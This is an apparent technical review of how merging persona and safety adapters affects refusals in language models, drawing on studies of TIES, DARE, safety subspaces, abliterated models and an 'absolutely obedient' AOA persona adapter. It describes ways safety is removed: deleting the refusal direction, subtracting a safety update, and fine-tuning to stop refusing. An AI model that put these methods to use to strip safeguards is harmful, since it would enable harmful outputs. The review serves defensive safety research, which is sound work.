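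| Method | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.20 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Linear average | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| SLERP of the updates, t = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| TIES without trimming, persona × 4.18 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| TIES keeping one entry per update | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| DARE at p = 0.5, one random draw, then sum | 0.40 | 1.60 | −1.20 |

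Without trimming, TIES removes the persona from the second and third entries, where the larger safety values decide the sign. If the persona update is scaled to the same norm as the safety update, the persona value decides the sign of the third entry, and TIES removes the safety value of −0.9 instead. Oddly, averaging in the small persona value shrinks the safety value from 1.0 to 0.6 in the first entry, where the signs agree, but the safety value stays at 0.8 in the second, where they disagree.

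Trimming protects the smaller update because each update keeps the same share of its own entries. If the positions and signs of the two updates' entries are unrelated, half of the persona's entries conflict with the safety update before trimming. After both updates are trimmed to 20%, only a tenth of the persona's remaining entries conflict.

TIES and DARE have to work on the product BA, and their results generally can't be factored back into thin matrices. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* that setting individual entries to zero breaks the relations between rows and columns that give an update its low-rank structure. They merged models trained separately to be helpful, honest and harmless, and their own method, which works on whole matrices, beat earlier merging methods by only 1% to 3%.

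### When refusal displaces harm classification

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one update is much larger than the other. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small assistant model, to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights.

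| Model | Harm levels classified correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classification only | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal only | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge preserved refusal but not classification. The two updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't opposed. But the refusal update's norm was 4 to 5 times as large in every layer. At that ratio, the larger of two orthogonal updates contributes 94% to 96% of the squared norm of their sum. SLERP and linear averaging gave almost the same scores because the models' weights were so close to parallel that the merging software treats them as parallel.

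Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in size between the two updates. TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favor of the refusal update. The refusal model had been trained on about 262,000 examples and the classification model on about 9,000. The researchers suspected that this had caused the imbalance, so they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

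| Merge with equal data | Harm levels classified correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

The share of entries in the refusal update larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but classification didn't recover. Under linear averaging it fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%, which is hard to explain if the size of the refusal update had suppressed it. DARE with TIES did best on classification, but the merged model refused only about as many jailbreaks as the original assistant. Choudhary and colleagues still think the rerun supports their explanation, because the balance shifted under that method. They acknowledge that the retrained model was also weaker at refusing on its own, at 77.0%, and they leave a merge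 with matched norms to later work.

Halving the classification update may have caused much of the drop in the classification score. Guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time if the levels were equally common, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the merged model often gave no valid level. The original assistant's score of 0.3% also suggests a problem with the answer format. Half of the classification update may be too little to teach that format, whatever it is merged with. Adding half of the update to the original assistant, with no refusal update, would test this.

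The result may be too pessimistic for personas, because a model can refuse in character but can't both refuse a prompt and give it a harm rating in the required format. But it does show that a merged model can pass its refusal test after losing almost everything the other update taught it. For a persona, only a test of the trait would detect that loss.

### Safety with professional knowledge

Early results on merging and safety were discouraging. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reported that existing merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

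MergeAlign, the method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), had better results with a plain sum. It adds two full-strength updates to the base Llama-3-8B model, one from a version trained on medicine or finance and the other from the released assistant. The safety column for each field gives the share of safe replies to prompts written to provoke harmful ones.

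| Model | Medical tests | Safety, medicine | Financial tests | Safety, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.4% | 29.7% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Released assistant | 58.1% | 98.8% | 70.8% | 98.8% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 74.1% | 97.9% |
| SLERP | 62.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% | 92.4% |

On average, the merged models kept nearly all of the expertise and gained nearly all of the safety, but some scores fell. On questions about financial reports, the merged model scored 67.6%, down from the expert's 74.4%, while its score on classifying the mood of financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%. With Qwen2.5 models, merging made a code expert safer with little loss of performance, but it made a maths expert worse at maths and less safe.

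Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP was less safe because it changes all the weights, not just the updates. A simpler explanation is that the SLERP model contained less of the assistant's update. SLERP on complete models is almost the same as linear averaging, so its two coefficients add up to about 1 in each layer, whereas MergeAlign gives each update a coefficient of 1.

This result probably overstates how well merging would work for a persona, because medical knowledge and refusal mostly matter on different prompts, while a persona affects every answer, including refusals. The assistant's update also includes all of its instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate safety training. Neither safety benchmark counts refusals of harmless requests.

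### Choosing the coefficients

If the starting model is already safe, there is only one coefficient to choose. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned safe assistants on ordinary tasks and then averaged each one with its own starting model. This amounts to turning the update down:

(1 − λ) · assistant + λ · fine-tuned model = assistant + λ · update

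Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on doctor-patient conversations raised its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, from 1.2% to 38.9%. Averaging lowered the rate to 4.1% and left the medical score nearly unchanged (0.571 before, 0.574 after). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging lowered the rate only from 12.4% to 11.1% on the same task, and raised it from 8.1% to 9.4% after training on tool use.

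SLERP left the medical LLaMA model with an attack success rate of 24.3%, six times the rate for linear averaging. The shape of the interpolation path can hardly explain the difference, since both methods follow nearly the same path between models this similar. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method based on task performance, so SLERP may have ended up with a larger λ. A developer who chooses the coefficient by persona quality could likewise pick one that weakens safety.

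Shrinking an update may also weaken a persona more than a skill. The medical score didn't drop when the update shrank, but trait scores fall fairly steadily as the coefficient decreases. A developer who halves a warmth adapter's coefficient to preserve refusals should expect a noticeably less warm assistant.

Aharon and colleagues found a similar pattern with their four sound adapters. Adding all four at full strength lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3%, while adding them at half strength left it at 70.5%. None of the adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, so the best a merge could do was preserve the model's maths ability, which is easier with a smaller change. Even at half strength, the merge lowered the score on a coding test by 6.7 points.

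Scaling down the safety update can make a model more accurate and better calibrated. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged released assistants with their raw base models. Keeping 70% of the assistant's update (a coefficient of 0.7) in Llama-3.1-8B raised its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 29.1% to 33.0%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.320 to 0.065. But toxicity increased as the merged models moved towards the raw base, and coefficients above 1 severely damaged performance. So if the "safety update" is an assistant's entire instruction tuning, a developer can't count on raising its coefficient to outweigh a troublesome persona.

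With two separate updates, a sensible first sweep tries the coefficients 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each, which makes 25 models. Those with a zero coefficient are the base model and the single-update models, which the developer needs anyway to calculate the interaction at each strength. Merging is quick (Thakkar and colleagues report three to four minutes on one GPU), so testing takes most of the time. The developer should choose the coefficients on one set of requests and report results on another, as Aharon and colleagues did with their maths questions. DARE also needs several random draws, because two runs of the same DARE merge in their experiments scored 62.2% and 58.0% on GSM8K, while no other method differed by more than 1.2 points between runs.

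A safety update stored in its own file is also easy to remove. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the update from a safe model can recover an unsafe one.

### An obedient character and a safety adapter

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*. They trained one adapter for Llama-2-7b-chat on 30 examples with an instruction saying that the model was no longer Llama, was now named AOA, and should be absolutely obedient to the user. They trained another on a similarly small set of harmful requests with refusals, some blunt and some conversational. They then added the two adapters, with coefficients that always summed to 1. GPT-4 rated the replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the share with the worst rating.

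| Obedience coefficient | Safety coefficient | Replies rated most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 44.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 40.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the last step, which lowered the rate by 3.2 in log-odds, compared with about 0.5 for the first three steps combined. A developer who had tested only the first few settings might have concluded that the safety adapter didn't work. At 0.4 the model kept its MMLU score but refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.3 the more balanced setting, although about a third of the replies to harmful requests still got the worst rating there.

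They first kept the obedience adapter at full strength and added increasing amounts of the safety adapter. This lowered the MMLU score and cut some answers short. Both problems are reasons to keep the total change small, but fixing the sum of the adapters' strengths at 1 makes the results harder to interpret, because strengthening the safety adapter also weakens the obedience adapter. Farn and colleagues found that weakening a harmful update can restore refusals without any safety adapter.

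Gudipudi and colleagues also checked that the merged model could still summarise text, but not whether it still behaved like AOA. Their grading notes describe replies in which the model gave the persona's introduction, "I am AOA, your absolutely obedient agent", and then refused on ethical grounds. GPT-4 rated these replies as harmful anyway, so part of the sudden improvement at 0.4 could come from the model dropping its introduction, not from refusing more often.

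Two additions would make this a much better test of merging a persona with safety. Running the obedience adapter at 0.6 with no safety adapter would separate the effect of weakening obedience from the effect of adding safety. It would also help to count how often the model still calls itself AOA at each setting, and to grade its replies without the opening line where it does so.

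## Whether the geometry of weights predicts or prevents interference

If developers could predict interference from the weights alone, they could avoid most of the work of testing a grid of merged models, since comparing two files of weights takes minutes. The usual candidate for such a measurement is the angle between the persona and safety updates. If the updates are orthogonal, perhaps neither disturbs the other. A related idea is to find a "safety subspace", meaning the directions in the weights that safety depends on, and keep the persona update out of it.

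In *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) trained three rank-4 adapters on GPT-2 Small, one each for questions about maths, medicine and finance, then simply added them in pairs. They compared the perplexity of each combination with that of a model trained on both subjects together. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts a text less well.

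| Pair | Typical cosine similarity | Perplexity compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and medicine | 0.051 | 9.1% lower |
| Maths and finance | 0.058 | 4.5% higher |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | 27.6% higher |

Pairs of adapters with more overlap did worse, consistent with the hope that overlap predicts interference, but there were only three pairs. When Cao and colleagues added an adapter trained on two subjects to an adapter for the third, the combination with the least overlap no longer did best.

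### What the angle leaves out

Let f be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing a harmful request. Let a be the persona update and b the safety update, each written as one long list of numbers. For small updates,

f(base + a + b) ≈ f(base) + gᵀa + gᵀb + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb

Here g is the gradient, the slope of f along each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Every term except the last also appears in a model with only one of the updates, or with neither. In the four-model comparison those terms cancel, which leaves

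interaction ≈ aᵀHb

Cosine similarity depends on aᵀb, not aᵀHb. The two agree only if f curves equally in every direction, and there is no reason to expect that in a neural network.

The geometry of weights can fail to predict interference even in a model with two weights, x and y. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 2 + 2y − 3xy, the persona update raises x by 1, and the safety update raises y by 1.

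| Model | x | y | Log-odds of refusal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Persona only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Safety only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and the persona does no harm by itself, yet the combined model refuses less than the base. The interaction is 1 − 2 − 4 + 2 = −3, which equals aᵀHb. Applying the safety update twice adds two updates with a cosine of 1, but their effects add exactly, raising the log-odds to 6.

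Products like xy occur throughout a layered network. If one layer multiplies its input by w₁ and the next multiplies the result by w₂, changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ adds a term δ₂δ₁ to their product that neither change produces alone. Updates to different layers have no entries in common, so they are always orthogonal, however strongly they interact. The interaction can have either sign, as *DisTaC* (2025) notes for the loss of merged models, so two updates may help each other.

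As in the earlier log-odds example, an interaction of zero wouldn't protect refusals, because the persona's own effect, gᵀa + ½aᵀHa, remains. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, addresses this by starting from the safety-trained model instead of the base. If safety training has reached a minimum of its loss, adding the persona at full strength raises that loss by about

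½aᵀHa

where H is now the curvature of the safety loss at the safety-trained model. The safety update has dropped out of the formula, so its angle to the persona update is irrelevant. What counts is how far the persona moves the weights in directions to which the safety loss is sensitive.

This better theory has not yet produced better predictions. In a transformer experiment with three random seeds, Moayedikia's curvature measure ranked merges by the damage they suffered, but no more accurately than the plain distance between the weights did. Curvature alone is not enough either, because a highly curved layer causes little trouble if fine-tuning barely changed it (*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, 2026). In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026), a measure of how much curvature varies between tasks failed to rank models. The vision model with the largest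 value gained least from a merging method that takes curvature into account.

Orthogonal adapters sometimes combine well. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (Li, Xiang and Guo, 2026) added two adapters to a video generator. One lets it produce a clip in blocks instead of all at once, and the other cuts the number of processing steps to four. The adapters' output directions were nearly orthogonal, and the combined model kept the original's image quality. But the adapters' norms were only 0.15% and 0.28% of the norms of the weights they changed. With updates that small, aᵀHb may be negligible at any angle. The paper also states the condition for combining adapters without interference in terms of H, not the ordinary angle.

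### Why unrelated adapters look orthogonal anyway

The cosine between two adapters is normally near zero, and this can happen even when both have learned the same thing. Because B starts at zero and A is random, the product BA is at first roughly the update that full fine-tuning would make, restricted to r random input directions out of d. Two adapters trained on the same data from different random starts therefore capture different parts of the same update, and their cosine is only about r/d, or 0.016 at rank 64 with 4,096 inputs.

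*Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between 150 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on a different Wikipedia article and questions about it. The 11,175 pairs had an average cosine of 0.0066, and none exceeded 0.013. Identical training signals with independent random starts would have given about 0.0018.

These nearly orthogonal adapters also had similar effects when the prompt included the article. An adapter trained on a different article provided 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter did, because all of them had mainly learned to extract answers from a supplied text. When Pulici and colleagues withheld the article and tested recall of its facts, the share fell to 2%, which they could not distinguish from zero. A persona adapter and a safety adapter could likewise share a side effect, such as longer or more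 cautious answers, even if their cosine similarity were near zero.

A large cosine, such as the average of +0.24 between trait adapters from the same end of a Big Five trait, is good evidence of shared content. But the expected cosine depends on whether the two adapters started from the same random A, so a developer should check this before comparing them.

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, trained adapters for the same image-classification tasks on seven versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Adapters from different versions were nearly orthogonal, and each version classified images almost as accurately with the sum of all the adapters as with its own. They warn that orthogonal weights don't guarantee that adapters trained for other versions leave a model's predictions unchanged, so they measured accuracy directly.

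### Making outputs orthogonal after training

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether strict orthogonality between adapters has a benefit. They trained adapters for 30 objects on the image generator SDXL and combined every possible pair, 435 in all. In each layer, a random mask assigned every output entry to at most one adapter, so the adapters' contributions were always exactly at right angles. The control used ordinary dropout, which discards the same share of entries but lets the adapters overlap.

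Five people compared the images and decided by majority which one showed both objects better. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases. That result alone is weak evidence against orthogonality, because discarding half the entries lowers image quality. But the dropout control also discards half the entries, and the orthogonal version beat it in only 52.7% of cases, so orthogonality itself evidently contributed almost nothing. The objects probably mix in later layers, which receive the sum of both contributions however well the masks separated them. Zhang and colleagues tested only image models, but language models also pass such sums from layer to layer.

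The corresponding evidence for language models is much thinner. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) merged question-answering adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, either by plain averaging or by averaging the updates' directions and sizes separately. They found no difference between the two methods and concluded that the geometry of the weights is not the main cause of interference. But the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the Mistral models about 1.2%. Models this inaccurate have hardly any ability left for interference to damage, so the two methods would have tied whether or not geometry mattered.

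### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used two candidates for the safety update: the difference in weights between a released assistant and its base model, and the change from fine-tuning the base model on safe answers only. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each update by how much of the update lies along them, and took the top-ranked directions as the candidate subspace.

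The researchers then fine-tuned the safe models further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If U holds the chosen directions as columns, the part of an update Δ inside the subspace is

UUᵀΔ

and the part outside is Δ − UUᵀΔ. As controls, they chose directions at random from the same update, or took them from a random matrix.

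Harmful training and maths training fitted into the subspace equally well, whereas harmful training would be expected to fit better if the subspace were specific to safety. Compared with random directions, the top directions also made models better at maths after maths training and more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which any update has a large effect.

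These directions had a modest advantage over random ones. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B's answers scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two controls. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.90, between the controls' 1.92 and 1.83. The case against a safety subspace therefore rests more on the lack of any difference between maths and harm than on the advantage over random directions.

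The opposite operation, removing the part of the update inside the subspace, was no more selective. Ponkshe and colleagues tried it on models trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Harmfulness fell, but maths ability also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. When they compared the updates directly, maths and harmful training overlapped most in the released assistants, while maths and safety training overlapped most in the models tuned on safe answers. This is surprising if safety has its own place in the model, because harmful training and safety training should then change the same part. The results held layer by layer, and also when the safety training used DPO.

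None of these updates was for a persona, but a persona update probably relies on the same influential directions. If so, removing those directions to protect refusals would also weaken the character.

### A direction that controls refusal

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some safety directions are distinct. The researchers started with "abliterated" models, which are public copies of an assistant with the direction that controls refusal deleted. Subtracting the abliterated weights from the original weights recovers what was deleted, and the main output directions of that difference form the safety subspace.

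Removing one such direction per layer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its attack success rate from 20% to 64%. Its GSM8K score fell only from 80% to 79%, and its MMLU score from 74% to 73%. Refusal therefore depends on something narrow that the model can lose while keeping almost all of its ability.

Their method, SubSafe-Merge, uses this to repair merges. Before adding an update Δ, it removes the part inside the subspace, leaving Δ − UUᵀΔ. The table shows the results for four updates that Ma and colleagues merged into Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6. The attack success rate before any merge was 20%.

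| Update merged into Qwen | Share inside the subspace | Attack success, plain merge | Attack success, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated with the same recipe | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Abliterated with another recipe | 32% | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned to remove refusals | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |

For the update in the first row, the repair was complete and did not reduce maths ability. The same repair on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 18%, close to the original 17%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered the rate from 59% to 48%, which only matches the original model. The method undoes damage from a merge but can't make up for weak safety in the starting model.

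The success in the first row is partly built in, because the subspace came from the same deletion method as the update. The last row is more worrying because that model learned to stop refusing through ordinary training on examples and preferences. Almost none of its update lay inside the subspace, so SubSafe-Merge could do almost nothing about it. The Alpaca model, whose training didn't target refusals, did less damage, but that damage also came from outside the subspace. A persona adapter's training resembles these two cases much more than it resembles abliteration.

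The share inside the subspace also fails as a warning sign. Among six public uncensored versions of Qwen, the one with a share of 99% gave harmful answers to 61% of requests, and the one with 0.1% did so for 63%. Adapters for maths, code, medicine, finance and law all had shares of about 0.1%. That is close to chance, since eight random directions out of the 3,584 in one of Qwen's layers would contain 0.2% of an unrelated update. So a share of 0.1% means only that an update has no special connection to this subspace.

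According to Ma and colleagues, Safe LoRA, an earlier method by Hsu and colleagues, estimates a subspace from a pair of aligned and unaligned models and projects the update onto it, whereas SubSafe-Merge keeps the part of the update outside its own subspace. Both choices can make sense, because Safe LoRA's subspace represents what alignment training changed and SubSafe-Merge's represents the refusal direction. But a developer who applies one method's projection to the other's subspace will discard the part of the update worth keeping. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are also a reason for caution with Safe LoRA's approach, since they found that harmful training works well inside a subspace built from alignment.

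### How both findings can be true

A direction can control refusal without containing everything the model learned in safety training. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations point far enough along some direction r. Deleting r from the weights stops the refusals, as it did in Qwen. But the activations point along r only after earlier layers have classified the request as harmful, and that classification may use the same knowledge and directions as everything else the model does.

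An update can therefore weaken refusal without writing anything along r. It may change the activations in another direction, which changes the input to a later layer, so that layer's original weights write less along r. Projection can't prevent this because it applies only to the update, not to the original weights. This would explain the result for the model fine-tuned to remove refusals, although Ma and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism.

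The two studies also worked at very different scales. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tried held 1% of the available directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096, and the larger ones held nearly all of them. A single refusal direction could lie in one of these subspaces without visibly affecting the average.

When a persona adapter lowers refusal, projection is still an easy way to test whether removing the overlap restores refusals without weakening the trait. If refusals don't change, something other than the overlap is causing the damage. No published study appears to have tried this on a persona.

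### Predicting a collapse

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, predict a much larger kind of failure, in which the merged model becomes far worse than the base at nearly everything. They first scale the updates to the same norm. For each weight, they then calculate the variance of the entries across the K updates: the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If two updates have entries 3 and −1 for some weight, the average square is 5, the squared average is 1 and the variance is 4. With V as the mean variance and c as the coefficient on the averaged update, the score is

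c · √(V / K)

Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 merges of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Seven were destructive, meaning that average accuracy dropped by more than 10 points or the model could no longer predict ordinary text. The other 15 were harmless, with no intermediate cases. A threshold of 0.0019 identified five of the seven destructive merges with no false positives. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them and were right about 12. Sign conflicts, which TIES-Merging targets, were more common in harmless merges than in destructive ones.

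The two misses show that no other threshold would have classified every merge correctly. Merging Qwen's coding model with its instruction-tuned version was destructive at a score of 0.00019, below the scores of two harmless merges. All seven destructive merges involved Qwen2.5 models, so the results for the other families show only that the score produced no false positives.

The score mostly measures the size of the updates. For two orthogonal updates with equal norms, the variance is half the average square, whatever the updates contain. In the experiments, the total size of the updates predicted collapse about as well as the variance did. This fits Moayedikia's result that plain distance did as well as curvature.

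Ordinary adapters are too small to come near the threshold. When two orthogonal updates of equal norm are applied at full strength, the score equals the typical size of an entry in one of them. The largest sound adapter that Aharon and colleagues measured had a norm of 16.6. If the whole update fell on the 5.6 billion weights of Llama's feed-forward layers, the typical entry would be 0.00022, about a ninth of the threshold. A persona and a safety adapter would almost certainly pass, even if the merge cut the refusal rate from 98% to 75%. One of the harmless merges combined a maths model with a role-play model, but Lee and colleagues measured general ability, not safety.

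The repair method, PRISM, averages the updates and then shrinks every entry of the average by an amount that depends on the variance, so that most entries become zero. It kept all five flagged merges close to the base model's accuracy. In the merge of a maths and a coding model, however, it applied an update with only 2.2% of the plain average's norm. Scaling the average down to the same norm also prevented the collapse, although PRISM did somewhat better on coding. If a persona update were shrunk to about 2% of its usual size, the persona would probably be hard to notice.

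### Training adapters to be orthogonal

Orthogonality may help more if the adapter learns under that constraint from the start. Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, train adapters one after another and add a penalty to the loss of each new one:

λ · Σ ‖BₖᵀBⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all earlier adapters j. Since the columns of B are the directions an adapter writes to, the penalty pushes the new adapter towards output directions that the earlier ones don't use.

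Das and Roy tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights (Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). Each model solved maths problems, then followed formatting instructions, then answered questions from TruthfulQA. They switched adapters between tasks but kept the model's stored activations, then compared its output probabilities with those after a clean start. The average KL divergence between the two, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical, fell from 6.58 with ordinary adapters to 0.52 with the penalty.

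That is a large effect, but it concerns leftovers from earlier tasks in a model that uses its adapters in turn, not two adapters merged into one set of weights. TruthfulQA, which Das and Roy call the safety task, covers popular misconceptions and doesn't test refusal of harmful requests. Also, an output close to the clean-start output is only as safe as that output.

A layer with 4,096 output dimensions has room for only 64 mutually orthogonal rank-64 adapters, so a chain of them can't grow indefinitely, contrary to what Das and Roy suggest. That is enough for one persona and one safety adapter, but a company with a hundred characters would have to let the persona adapters overlap with each other and keep only the safety adapter's directions free.

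*A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a closer analogue of merging. It trains adapters that control features of lung nodules in artificial X-ray images, with a penalty on

‖W₁W₂ᵀ‖²

where W₁ and W₂ are two updates. This discourages the adapters from responding to the same input directions, whereas the penalty from Das and Roy concerns output directions. Pairs trained this way followed the requested features better after simple averaging than separately trained pairs did.

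These results are more encouraging than those from Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because an adapter can still learn the effect another way when a penalty blocks the easiest one during training, whereas random masks applied afterwards delete part of what it learned. But neither penalty stops an adapter in one layer from changing the inputs to an adapter in the next. A penalty during persona training also requires a finished safety adapter, so the two modules are no longer independent. If the company replaces the safety adapter, its old persona adapters may overlap with the new one.

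### Measurements worth taking

Norms are the most useful measurement because they reveal empty adapters and severe imbalances, and they predicted damage at least as well as more elaborate measures. Lee and colleagues' score takes about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion weights and is worth calculating for fully fine-tuned models, which can be large enough to collapse.

Overlap is worth measuring separately for each layer's inputs and outputs. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) defines such measures from the main directions of each update. If a layer has unusually high overlap, it is sensible to try a smaller coefficient there. Low overlap doesn't justify skipping a test, for the same reasons that a low cosine doesn't.

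A measurement based on the expansion at the start of this section may be more useful than any angle. A developer can use the safe model to calculate g, the gradient of the log-odds of refusal on a set of harmful requests, and take its dot product with the persona update a. This product, gᵀa, estimates how much the persona will change refusal before anyone builds the merged model. The same calculation on harmless requests estimates over-refusal. Both estimates ignore curvature, so they may fail for a full-strength adapter, and they would need checking against real merges before anyone relied on them.

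Small norms and low overlaps cannot guarantee that a merge is safe, even together. When a Qwen model was fine-tuned to remove refusals, its update was only 12% as large as the difference between the original and abliterated models, and only 0.1% of the update lay inside the refusal subspace. Merging it at a coefficient of 0.6 still raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47%.

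## Training order, joint training and switching between adapters

A developer who doesn't want to rely on merging can train one update on top of the other, train for character and safety together, or keep several adapters and run one at a time. These methods take more work than adding two finished updates, but they can deal with conflicts that a merge leaves in place.

### What the second training run can correct

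Let P(w) be the update that persona training produces when it starts from weights w, and S(w) the update that safety training produces. From a base model θ, the possible results are

separate training: θ + P(θ) + S(θ)

persona last: θ + S(θ) + P(θ + S(θ))

safety last: θ + P(θ) + S(θ + P(θ))

When persona and safety adapters are trained separately, neither is trained with the other's update in place. When they are trained in sequence, the second run starts with the first update applied, so it can compensate for any effect that update had on the second run's objective. But the second run isn't trained to preserve the first objective, so persona training that follows safety training won't repair refusals unless its data include refusals.

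For example, in the two-weight model from the discussion of geometry, the log-odds of refusal are 2 + 2y − 3xy, and the persona sets x to 1. Suppose that the trait depends only on x, and that safety training changes only y and stops when the log-odds reach 4. From the base, where x is 0, safety training raises y to 1. With the persona in place, the log-odds are 2 − y, so safety training has to lower y to −2.

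| Procedure | x | y | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training, then merging | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Persona last | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Safety last | 1 | −2 | 98.2% |
| Safety last, persona later removed | 0 | −2 | 11.9% |

Safety training works best here when it comes last, but the resulting update only works well with that persona. With the persona removed, the safety-trained model refuses far less often than the base model, which refused 88.1% of the time. The effect is unlikely to be this extreme in real models, but a developer who trains safety last should still test the model without the persona before letting users switch it off.

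### Experiments on training order

No one seems to have compared these orders using a persona adapter, so the evidence comes from other kinds of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an earlier two-stage comparison by Ung and colleagues, in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

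In their own experiment, they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in sequence, with each new adapter trained on a model that already contained the earlier ones. Across the six possible orders, both models ended with a higher attack success rate than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. A team that adds a persona to a safe assistant and then adds a language adapter therefore needs to test refusals again after the language adapter.

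Safety training lasted much better in the experiments by Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model operates simulated tools. A user might ask it to free up disk space, for instance, and a safe agent would avoid deleting important files. Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights learned from preferences for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

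persistence = [safety(safety, then helpfulness) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

The model trained on safety and then helpfulness had a safety score 84% of the way from that of a model trained only on helpfulness to that of a model trained only on safety. For example, if the helpfulness-only model scored 1.0 and the safety-only model scored 2.0, the model trained on both would score 1.84.

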